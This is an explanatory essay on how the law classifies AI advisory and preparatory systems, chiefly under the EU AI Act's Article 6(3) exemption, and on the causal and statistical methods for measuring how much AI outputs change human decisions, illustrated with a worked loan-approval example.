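# Measuring how much AI advice determines human decisions

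## What "preparatory" means in law, and what would have to be measured

Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that courts, hospitals, banks and public offices use produce a score, ranking, summary or recommendation, which a person reads before making the decision. This is the system's advisory output. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have studied empirically for decades how far advisory outputs determine decisions. The question has recently become a legal one too, because several new laws put heavy duties on systems that shape decisions about people and light duties on systems that only help someone prepare to decide. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 draws this distinction in unusual detail, and "preparatory" is one of its words for the category with lighter duties.

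Suppose an official in a public health fund has to decide whether a person with a chronic illness qualifies for long-term care. In one office, an AI system summarises the medical reports in the person's file. In another, it processes the same reports and recommends refusal. Either way, the official reads the output, looks at as much of the file as time allows, and signs. Under the interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the maker of the summariser can claim an exemption from nearly all the duties that the maker of the recommending system must meet. But we can't tell from either description how often the output changes the official's decision. An experienced official may disregard the recommendation, while a summary that leaves out one specialist's finding may determine the outcome.

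### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Annex III sets out a closed list of uses in each of eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and essential public services. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system is high-risk by default if its provider, the body that develops it and puts it on the market or into service, intends it for a listed use. The provider must then meet requirements, including ones on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

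Article 6(3) offers a way out. A provider may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicates.
- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text.
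- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. A check for anomalies in a teacher's grading is the standard example.
- (d) It performs a task preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files.

These conditions differ mainly in timing. Conditions (b) and (c) concern systems that act after a person has finished, and condition (d) concerns systems that act before the person starts. A narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for, may take place during the assessment if it stays clearly defined and limited. A system that scores or ranks the material, or labels documents "useful" and "less useful", makes a value judgement, so the Commission does not regard its task as narrow.

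A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A system that predicts whether a claimant will commit fraud therefore cannot qualify for the exemption, however little attention officials pay to its score. Because this rule excludes most risk scores about individuals, a system's influence on decisions matters to the exemption largely for software that searches, sorts, translates, extracts and summarises.

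The four conditions reflect a more general idea in Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a system without material influence as one that has no "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making", whether a human or a machine decides. For preparatory tasks, the recital uses different wording: the possible impact of the output must be "very low in terms of representing a risk for the assessment to follow".

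The two formulas are not quite consistent. The first rules out any impact on substance, while the second allows a very low impact, which is a matter of degree. A summariser that alters one decision in two hundred would pass under the second and, on a strict reading, fail under the first. "Possible" impact also concerns what an output could do, whereas influence on "the outcome" seems to concern what it did.

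It is also unclear how the general idea relates to the four conditions. According to the Commission, the conditions are exhaustive, and a provider makes no separate assessment of whether its system poses a risk. But the Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly, and in light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome. If that is right, proof that a supposedly preparatory tool changes many decisions would count against its exemption, but a provider could not gain an exemption by proving that officials ignore its system's recommendations, because a recommendation fits none of the four conditions.

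### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But market surveillance authorities will presumably start from the guidelines, which are far more detailed than the Act.

In paragraph 70 the Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which a provider intends a system, and so does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if meeting that requirement took a system out of the high-risk class. Under paragraph 71, a provider may cite human involvement only as part of a demonstration that the system's task really is procedural or preparatory, or that the system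 only improves finished work. Simply writing a human reviewer into the instructions has no effect on the system's classification.

Under paragraphs 75 and 76, the Commission treats several systems as one where their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Otherwise a provider could split a high-risk product into harmless-looking modules and exempt them one at a time. The rule also covers AI agents that coordinate their actions. A preparatory component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. So if the health fund's summary goes to the official and also into a second system that recommends an outcome, the summariser loses its exemption. Anyone measuring influence would also have to assess the systems together, because modules that each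 have a small effect on a decision may have a considerable effect when combined.

Under paragraphs 104 to 108, a preparatory task occurs before the actual assessment. Whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the decision-making process and its proximity to the final human decision. Indexing and linking are preparatory because they add structure to the material without assessing it. An output that a human operator is meant to take into account can still be preparatory if it is a general input, such as references to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. In the Commission's view, a system that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role, so the exemption for preparatory tasks is not available.

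The Commission works this out for public benefits with a long series of examples, some of which come very close to one another.

| What the official receives | Classification | The Commission's ground |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation on whether to grant unemployment benefit, for what period and in what amount | High-risk | The system evaluates eligibility and recommends an outcome |
| A flag on an application that may be irregular or fraudulent, after which the official investigates | High-risk | The flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
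| Answers to legal questions about one particular application | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
| A preliminary assessment of whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth | High-risk | It is a decisive step towards further examination, even though the official decides on the referral |
| Answers to factual questions about the applicant, such as age | Exempt | The system supplies existing facts without evaluating them, and the official must review them |
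| A summary of medical reports | Exempt | The system only summarises, and the official must review the relevant information before deciding |
| A translation of the application | Exempt | Translation is unavoidable but does not decide eligibility |

In these examples, the Commission sorts outputs by kind, and only loosely by how much they change the decision. The clearest case is the chatbot that answers factual questions, which the Commission exempts even though it concedes that the official's decision "depends on the answers given by the chatbot". Where a benefit has an age limit, a wrong answer about the applicant's age settles the claim. Changing this chatbot's output may move the decision more than changing any recommendation would, because an official has reasons to argue with a recommendation but seldom has a reason to argue with a date of birth. The exemption has a defensible rationale,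 which is that a system that reports facts leaves the official to weigh them, but this rationale concerns who exercises judgement and not how much the output affects the decision.

The step in paragraph 108 from "specific recommendation" to "decisive role" needs no evidence if it is a rule of classification. If it describes how officials behave, it is a generalisation that is true in some offices and false in others. How often it is true depends on things the paragraph leaves out, such as the workload, the quality of the advice and what else the official knows.

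The summariser is harder to classify. It is exempt partly on the condition that the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The draft has a similar example in which software transcribes a conversation between an official and an applicant and summarises it. The official took part in the conversation and can check the summary, so the Commission regards the output as supporting and not decisive. In both examples, the Commission assumes that the official does check. A provider can promise this in the instructions for use, and the Act defines a system's intended purpose by reference to the instructions, the sales materials and the technical documentation. But only observation can establish whether officials with forty files a day go back to the reports.

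The Commission counts a flag for possible fraud as a material influence even though an official investigates every flagged claim and is free to clear it, because the flag determines who waits and who must answer questions. It reasons the same way about systems that rank applicants for social housing or home care. This reading widens the notion of a decision beyond the final grant or refusal. A study that looked only at those outcomes might find no effect from the flag, so a measurement that followed the Commission's reading would also have to record delays and investigations.

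Providers apply these rules to their own systems before the systems reach the market, when there may be no decisions to study yet. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The obligations for high-risk systems then do not apply, but an authority can penalize the provider if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules.

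The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the duties to document and register but shortened the registration form. One deleted item is the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not high-risk. The public entry will therefore give the condition the provider relies on but not the reasoning, which national authorities can still request.

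The same regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline note updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. Systems already on the market by that date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A benefits office could therefore run an older tool for several years before the tool's classification has any effect.

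The guidelines are still a draft, so the wording of paragraphs 104 to 108 could change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its AI Act service desk, says that the public consultation ends on 23 July 2026 and that formal adoption will follow. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not done so by late November, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists a new draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments among the fortnight's developments, but no final classification guidelines.

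### Other tests of the same kind

The AI Act is one of several laws whose application depends on how much a machine contributes to a human decision. The oldest relevant one is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Early on, European data protection authorities issued guidelines under which human oversight counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which any signature would defeat the right.

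The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA computes the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes the figure to banks, which SCHUFA said make the lending decision themselves. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 but kept the word "solely", so the problem the Court faced would remain.

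Britain inherited Article 22 and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament did not define "meaningful" further.

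California's privacy regulator defines automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that part, so the final regulations exclude most advisory systems whose output a competent person reviews. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

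Colorado took the opposite approach in its 2024 AI Act. As first passed, the Act defined an AI output as a "substantial factor" if it assists in making a consequential decision and is capable of altering the outcome. This is a low bar, since almost any relevant information is capable of altering some outcome. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 and kept negotiating its terms, so the definition is more useful as an example of how to draft such a test than as a settled rule.

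US federal agencies work under an April 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum that classes AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This classification can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision.

The British and Californian tests depend on whether a competent person considered the output and could have decided otherwise. "Draws strongly", "substantial factor" and "principal basis" concern how much weight the output carried, and each sets a different threshold. If a recommendation changes the decision in one close case out of fifty, it can alter an outcome, which would satisfy Colorado's original definition. Hardly anyone would call it a principal basis for the other forty-nine decisions. An official who considers it carefully each time is meaningfully involved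 in all fifty, including the one it changed.

### Agreement is not influence

No legislature or court behind these tests has specified how often an output must change the result before it "materially" influences decisions, or how heavily a bank must rely on a score before it draws on it "strongly". There may be good reasons for that, and whether a number could serve as a legal test is a separate question. But anyone who applies the tests to a real office will want evidence, and the most readily available evidence is a log of how often the official's decisions match the system's recommendations.

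The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the cause. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Suppose that in the office where the system recommends, 90 of the last 100 decisions match, giving an agreement rate of 90% and ten overrides. If the same official, with the same files and no recommendation, would have reached the recommended result in 85 of them, the recommendation added five matches. If only 50 would have matched anyway, it added 40. The log would be the same in both cases, so the agreement rate alone is weak evidence of how much the recommendation affected the decisions.

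High agreement without influence is unsurprising, because the system and the official work from the same file and apply the same rules, and many files are easy. A system trained on the office's past decisions in effect forecasts what the official will do. The more accurate the forecast, the higher the agreement rate, even if the official never opens the output.

The finding in the SCHUFA case has this weakness. Banks refused almost all applicants with low scores, but that is an agreement rate for one group, and a bank that checked those applicants' unpaid debts itself might have refused most of them too. The Court's conclusion may well be correct, particularly if the banks knew little about applicants beyond the score. But the inference then depends on what else the banks knew as well as on how often they refused.

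An agreement rate cannot be computed for the summariser, because a summary contains no recommendation for a decision to match or override. The same is true of translations, search results and lists of legal provisions, which are the outputs most likely to count as preparatory. An office therefore cannot use the measure that is easiest to compute on the very systems whose exemption depends on low influence.

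The quantity of interest is the share of decisions changed, which is the proportion of individual cases that would have come out differently without the AI output. It applies to both summaries and recommendations. In the example with 90 and 85 matches, the share is at least five in a hundred. It may be higher, because the output may also have pushed the official away from the recommended result in some files, and those changes offset changes towards it in the count of matches.

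The 85 does not appear in any log, because the official decides each file once, with the output or without it, and nobody observes the decision the official would otherwise have made. Researchers get around this with randomised trials. In a withholding trial, chance determines, case by case or person by person, whether the decision-maker sees the AI output. The two groups are therefore alike on average in every other respect, and a difference between their decisions larger than chance would produce comes from the output. That difference is the provision effect, the change in decisions caused by showing the output instead of withholding it. Other experiments show everyone an output and randomly vary what it recommends, which yields the content effect. Researchers can turn such comparisons into a single figure in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

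Psychology gives two reasons to expect that AI outputs will sometimes sway people more than they should. The first is anchoring, in which a number or view that someone sees first pulls their later judgement towards it. The Commission treats the fact that a preparatory task comes before the assessment as one sign that it is harmless, but research on anchoring finds that what people see first has an especially strong influence on them. A summary that opens with "mild symptoms" may anchor the reader's judgement, while a bare list of documents may not.

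Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. It is narrower than influence, because an output that corrects an official's mistake also changes the decision but would not appear in a count of automation errors. Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. This duty does not cover an exempt summariser, even though the exemption is based on the assumption that an official checks the summary against the reports.

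## Ways to define influence as a quantity

The effect of AI output on an official's decision is a comparison between two decisions on the same file: D(1), which the official makes after seeing the output, and D(0), which the same official would make without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because either could happen but only one does. The output changed the decision if D(1) and D(0) differ. We can observe only one of them for each file, so a larger sample doesn't reveal the missing decisions.

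In a hypothetical example, a lender's AI system recommends refusing 400 of 1,000 loan applications and approving the other 600. The lender's loan officers decide as follows.

| AI recommendation | Files | Refusals without the output | Refusals with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 400 | 200 | 260 |
| Approve | 600 | 60 | 0 |
| All files | 1,000 | 260 | 260 |

The total number of refusals is the same in both columns. Decisions match the recommendation in 740 files without the output (200 refusals and 540 approvals) and in 860 files with it, so agreement rises from 74% to 86%.

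Figures like these, here scaled to 1,000 files, come from a large withholding trial. The system has to compute a recommendation even for the files where the officer does not see it, so that researchers can sort those files into the rows of the table. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) makes this requirement explicit in its framework for such trials and applies the framework to a trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin.

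The comparison also assumes that showing the output for one file does not affect the decision on another. This can fail, because an officer who has read fifty recommendations may have learned what leads the system to recommend refusal, and may apply that to the fifty-first file, where the output is missing. D(0) is then the decision of someone who works with the system every day but does not see its output for this file. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes this decision from the one the same person would make if the system did not exist. It also lets the response to a recommendation depend on the system's whole pattern of recommendations, since "refuse" is less informative when the software recommends it for nearly everyone. An estimate of influence therefore applies to one system in one office, and may not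 hold for the next version of the software.

### Three quantities

The provision effect is the average difference between D(1) and D(0), counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. It measures how the refusal rate changes when the lender switches the output on, which is most of what a treasurer needs to know to forecast the volume of lending. For the lender as a whole, the effect is 26% minus 26%, or zero. It is plus 15 percentage points among the files that the system recommends refusing (from 50% to 65%) and minus 10 points among the rest (from 10% to zero). The two cancel out because the second group is larger.

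A rejected applicant can't learn from the average effect whether the recommendation changed their own decision. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half of the users shown each version click. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and the reverse, and the average effect is zero in both cases. In the loan example, measuring the effect on agreement with the recommendation instead of on refusals gives plus 12 points and stops the effects in the two groups of files from cancelling each other. Within a group, however, changes towards the recommendation can still cancel changes away from it.

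The content effect is the change in decisions when the officer always sees an output and only the recommendation varies. Suppose a second experiment takes the 400 files in the first row and tells officers, for a random half, that the system recommends approval. Scaled up to all 400 files, the result is 120 refusals instead of 260. The content effect here is 35 percentage points, more than twice the provision effect on the same files. It measures how far a mistake, a bias or a deliberate manipulation in the system would carry through to decisions. For a summariser, the equivalent is to vary what the summary includes or puts first. Researchers can seldom give officials wrong advice about real people, so most estimates come from hypothetical or closed cases.

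The share of decisions changed is the proportion of people who received a different decision because the official saw the AI's output. Of the three quantities, it is the closest to the AI Act's idea of an influence on the outcome. It is also the only one that even a perfectly run trial with unlimited files usually cannot determine.

### From refusal rates to a range

Although the share of decisions changed is unknown, the refusal rates limit it. Take a group of files with the same recommendation, and let p0 and p1 be the refusal rates without and with the output. Let c be the share of files that officers refuse either way. They then refuse a share p0 − c only without the output, and a share p1 − c only with it. Adding the two gives

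share changed = p0 + p1 − 2c.

The trial reveals p0 and p1 but not c. The overlap c cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It cannot be below zero either, and if p0 and p1 add up to more than 100%, at least the excess must overlap. Putting these extreme values of c into the formula gives

|p1 − p0| ≤ share changed ≤ the smaller of (p0 + p1) and (2 − p0 − p1).

In the first row of the table, p0 is 50% and p1 is 65%, so the share of decisions changed lies between 15% and 85%, or 60 to 340 files. At the lower end, officers refuse the same 200 applicants they would have refused without the output, and 60 more. At the upper end, the output leads them to approve 140 applicants they would have refused and to refuse 200 they would have approved. In the second row, officers who see the output approve everyone, so both limits equal 10% and exactly 60 decisions changed. Across both rows,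 the output changed between 120 and 400 of the 1,000 decisions, or 12% to 40%.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the limits for changes in one direction and show that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or data. The limits for the other direction follow by subtraction. Kallus proves that a trial can determine the exact share of people harmed by a change only in degenerate cases, where everyone within each group of similar people has the same outcome under one of the two conditions. The lender's second row is such a case, but real offices will rarely produce one.

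Information about the files narrows the range. If the lender ignored the recommendations and used only the totals, p0 and p1 would both be 26% and the range would run from 0% to 52%. Sorting the files by recommendation narrows this to 12% to 40%. Suppose also that 200 of the 400 applicants in the first row have a recorded default, and that officers refuse 180 of these without the output and all 200 with it. Among the other 200, they refuse 20 without it and 60 with it. The same formula gives 20 changed decisions among applicants with a recorded default and 40 to 80 among those without one. Adding the 60 from the second row gives a range of 12% to 16% for the whole office. A trial with good records on each file may therefore give a narrower range for the share of decisions changed than a much larger trial with poor records. The characteristics used for sorting must date from before the official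 saw the output, and small groups bring more sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty already shown by the range.

The result also depends on the denominator. Officers who saw the output refused 260 people, all of them in the first row. Between 60 and 200 of these people would otherwise have received the loan, so the chance that a given refusal depended on the output is between 23% and 77%. Tian and Pearl call this chance the probability of necessity. Its lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two refusal rates (here 65/50, or 1.3). They note that courts have often required a ratio above 2 before attributing an illness to an exposure, which puts the lower limit above one half. The lender's ratio is lower, but the upper limit shows that the output may still have caused most of the refusals. The same table therefore gives a minimum of 12% of all decisions and 23% of refusals,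 and anyone setting a legal threshold would have to specify which denominator to use.

### Assuming that advice never backfires

Assuming monotonicity reduces the range to a single number. Monotonicity here means that a recommendation never causes the officer to do the opposite. A recommended refusal never leads the officer to approve a loan they would otherwise have refused, and a recommended approval never leads them to refuse one they would otherwise have approved. The only changed decisions are then the 60 extra refusals in the first row and the 60 extra approvals in the second, so the share of decisions changed is 12%.

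That 12% is also the rise in agreement, from 74% to 86%. The rise equals the share of decisions that change towards the recommendation minus the share that change away from it. If a share y of all decisions changes away from the recommendation, then 12% + y must change towards it, and the total share changed is 12% + 2y. In the lender's case y can be at most 14%, so the total can be at most 40%.

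McLaughlin and Spiess defend monotonicity as a description of sensible behaviour. They argue that an officer who thinks a recommendation is bad will ignore it, and that acting against it would usually require a badly designed system or an officer with perverse incentives. I think this argument is too hasty, or at least fits the typical case better than the exceptions that matter.

 Three ordinary situations break the assumption without any perversity.

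A recommendation can push a decision away from what it recommends. An officer who would have refused at a glance may, on seeing a recommendation to refuse, open the file properly and discover that a missed payment was the bank's own error. This is human oversight working as intended. A refusal recommendation with a risk score of 55 may also reassure an officer who expected 90. And some people resist being told what to do. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) found in studies of consumers that unsolicited advice against a person's first impression could provoke the contrary choice. Whether professionals react like this to software is less clear. In the experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts whose AI adviser never abstained became less willing to accept its advice, but the decline was larger among those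 who had met fewer early disagreements. Annoyance at being contradicted would have produced the opposite pattern.

A trial can refute monotonicity but cannot prove it. If officers refuse first-time borrowers less often when they see a recommendation to refuse them, the recommendation must have moved some decisions away from refusal. Even if no group shows this pattern, decisions within a group may still have moved in both directions. A compromise is to assume that the share of decisions that moved away from the recommendation is below a small limit, instead of zero. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) traces this approach to work by Mueller and Pearl on "limited harm". If at most 2% of the lender's decisions moved away from the recommendation, the recommendation changed between 12% and 16% of all decisions.

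*Causal inference for ordinal outcomes* (2015) points out that monotonicity is also less useful for decisions with more than two possible results. Suppose that officers grant 100 full loans and 100 reduced ones without the output, and with it they grant 100 reduced loans and refuse 100 applicants. Every applicant may have dropped one step, which would mean 200 changed decisions, or the 100 full loans may have become refusals while the reduced loans stayed the same, which would mean only 100. Both cases satisfy monotonicity because no applicant moved upwards. The assumption hardly makes sense for a summariser, because a summary has no recommended direction, so researchers would usually have to report a range.

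### Asking for the decision twice

One way to get the missing decision is to have the officer decide alone, then see the output and decide again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance on this basis, as the probability that the final decision follows the AI when the AI and the person's own judgement differ, so reliance is undefined when the two agree.

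Without the output, the lender's officers would decide against the recommendation in 260 files. Under monotonicity, the output switches their decision in 120 of these, so reliance is 46%, although the output changed only 12% of all decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first choice, close to the lender's 46%. But in an office where the system and the officers disagree on one file in twenty, the same switching rate would change about 2% of decisions. Weight of advice, the usual laboratory measure for numerical estimates, also depends on a recorded first estimate.

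Recording a first decision before showing the advice can distort the result. People may defend a choice they have committed to, and they sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, so the design needs a control group that looks at the file twice and sees nothing new. The problem is more serious for preparatory tools, because the official normally sees their output before forming a view. An experiment that asks for the view first removes much of the anchoring it needs to measure.

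### Sorting cases by how the decision would respond

Principal stratification means sorting cases by their potential outcomes, including those nobody observes. The two potential decisions, D(0) and D(1), define four groups, or strata: files officers refuse either way, files they approve either way, files they refuse only with the output, and files they refuse only without it. The share of decisions changed is the combined share of the last two groups. Under monotonicity, one of these two groups is empty among files with the same recommendation.

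McLaughlin and Spiess add a third potential decision by separating a recommendation to refuse, a recommendation to approve and no recommendation. This gives eight combinations, which they group into four types of response:

- Ignore: the decision is the same in all three situations.
- Comply: the officer adopts whichever recommendation appears.
- Defy: the officer does the opposite of whichever recommendation appears.
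- Change: either recommendation produces the same decision, and its absence produces the other one.

Their version of monotonicity rules out the last two. The lender's 400 recommended refusals then fall into three groups. Officers refuse 120 applicants and approve 140 whatever the system recommends, and they comply with the recommendation for the remaining 140. Without a recommendation, officers would have approved 60 of those 140 and refused the other 80, though they would have approved the 80 if the system had recommended it.

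These 80 files account for the difference between the content effect (140 files) and the provision effect (60 files). In each, showing the output did not change the decision, but a different output would have. Whether the AI "influenced" these decisions depends on which comparison is used. A regulator worried about the present system would leave them out, while one worried about a future fault in it would count them.

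*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) also uses principal stratification, but sorts arrested people by what they would do if a judge detained or released them. "Safe" people would commit no new offence either way, "preventable" cases would offend only if released, and "risky" cases would offend either way. The paper then estimates how showing the judge a risk score changes decisions within each group. For the lender, the corresponding question would be whether the additional refusals fall on people who would have defaulted. That question concerns the quality of the influence, and the sizes of these groups don't measure how many decisions changed.

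The estimates need strong assumptions. The score must affect the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and detention must never make an offence more likely. With randomisation, these two assumptions are enough to establish the direction of each effect. To estimate the size of each effect, Imai and colleagues also assume that their data contain everything that affects both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. They doubt this assumption because judges sometimes hear about a person's job or family in court, so they test how much such missing information would change the results. In either use of the method, a researcher can estimate how large a stratum is but generally cannot tell whether a particular file belongs to it.

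### Influence through earlier steps

An output can change a decision even if the official gives it no weight when deciding. Suppose officers who do not see the output phone the applicant's employer in 150 of the lender's 600 recommended approvals, find 60 false income statements, and refuse those applicants. Officers who see "approve" make no calls and refuse nobody. The output changed 60 decisions because it led officers not to call. An officer asked about any of these 60 files could honestly say that it contained nothing against the applicant.

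Mediation analysis divides an effect between such paths. Let M(1) be the checks an officer makes with the output and M(0) the checks the officer makes without it. The indirect effect is the change in the decision when the output stays visible and the checks move from M(0) to M(1). The direct effect is the change when the checks stay at M(0) and the output is added. The two sum to the provision effect. If an officer who had made the calls would have refused the 60 applicants whatever the system recommended, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is the entire provision effect of −10 points.

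*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models this path mathematically. A perfectly rational decision-maker receives AI advice, then chooses how much more information to gather, which takes effort. If there are only two possible states of the world (the borrower will repay or will not), the advice never worsens the final decision on average. With three or more states it can, because the advice may make the person confident enough to skip further checks that would have produced valuable information, or may draw attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes. The paper has no data on how often this happens, but it shows that advice can worsen decisions without any automation bias, because checking takes effort.

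This path matters especially for the exemption for preparatory tasks. A search tool or a summariser makes no recommendation, so it influences decisions largely through what the official reads, checks or overlooks. A study that measured only how much weight officials give the output when they decide would miss most of that influence.

A withholding trial measures the total effect of the AI's output on decisions. Separating the part that works through officers' checks from the rest is much harder, because the trial randomizes who sees the output but not who phones employers. Researchers also never observe an officer who sees the output but makes the same checks they would have made without it. They have to assume that they have measured everything that affects both the checks and the decision. Comparing only the files in which officers phoned an employer does not solve the problem. Officers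 who phone despite a recommendation to approve probably do so because something troubles them, so their files are worse than the phoned files in the group without the output. A cleaner design requires calls in a random subset of files. It shows how much the output would still affect decisions if everyone had to check, which is probably what an office manager wants to know.

### Human responsibility as unexplained variation

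Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach the problem from the human side, using information theory. They start from entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain a result is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain result has an entropy of 0. For a result with probabilities p, the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If X is the person's decision and Y is the system's output, and the person has the final word, human responsibility is

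Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the output is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. The ratio is 1 if the decision is statistically independent of the output, and 0 if the output perfectly predicts the decision.

With the output visible, the lender's officers refuse 26% of applicants, so H(X) is 0.827 bits. They always approve after a recommendation to approve, so no uncertainty remains in those files. After a recommendation to refuse, they refuse 65% of the time, which leaves 0.934 bits. These recommendations make up 40% of files, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.934, or 0.374 bits, and human responsibility is 0.374/0.827, about 45%.

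The other 55% cannot all be attributed to the AI, because the measure, like the agreement rate, also picks up officers and the system responding to the same facts. Applying the same formula to the files in which officers never saw the output, using the recommendations that the system computed anyway, gives 0.681/0.827, or 82%. The remaining 18% cannot be influence, because the officers had not seen the recommendations. However, the drop from 82% to 45% in a randomised comparison is evidence that the output affected the decisions.

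Extreme cases show the same thing. An officer who tosses a coin for each file has a responsibility of 1. An expert who never opens the output but always reaches the same result as a very good system has a responsibility of 0. So does an officer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends. Douer and Meyer describe the ratio as the human's unique contribution, which is fair if "unique" means the part of the decision that the output does not predict.

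To estimate it, an office needs only a log of outputs and decisions from a period in which neither the mix of files nor the officers' habits changed. Douer and Meyer also calculate what responsibility should be in theory, for a rational person who knows how accurate the system is. In their model of a weapon system that classifies targets, human responsibility falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, even though the operator can override every classification. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested such predictions with a simple classification task. The predictions correlated strongly with participants' measured responsibility, except for people who were bad at the task and had a much better system to help them.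 These people relied on the system less than they should have.

The original measure does not apply to a single refusal, because entropy is an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added measures for a single past event. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, return to the comparison between D(1) and D(0). They measure the blame for introducing an AI system by how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with people deciding alone, with a discount if it saves costs. This measure is causal, but it offsets losses with gains, as the provision effect does. If the lender's 60 additional refusals are all mistakes and its 60 additional approvals all fix mistakes that people would have made alone, the error rate stays the same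 and the blame is zero, although 60 people have lost loans they would otherwise have received.

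## Laboratory experiments on anchoring and advice-taking

In a laboratory, researchers decide who sees a piece of advice, what it recommends and how good it is. They can use worthless advice, so that any influence it has must be an error. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did this in an experiment published in 1974. They showed each participant a spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65.

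### Anchoring in sentences and damages

An irrelevant number can sway legal professionals even in a matter they handle for a living. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal professionals a criminal case and a sentencing demand, and asked what sentence they would impose. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, and in another the participants knew that it was random. In a third, the participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 9 imposed about eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 imposed about five. Greater expertise did not reduce the effect.

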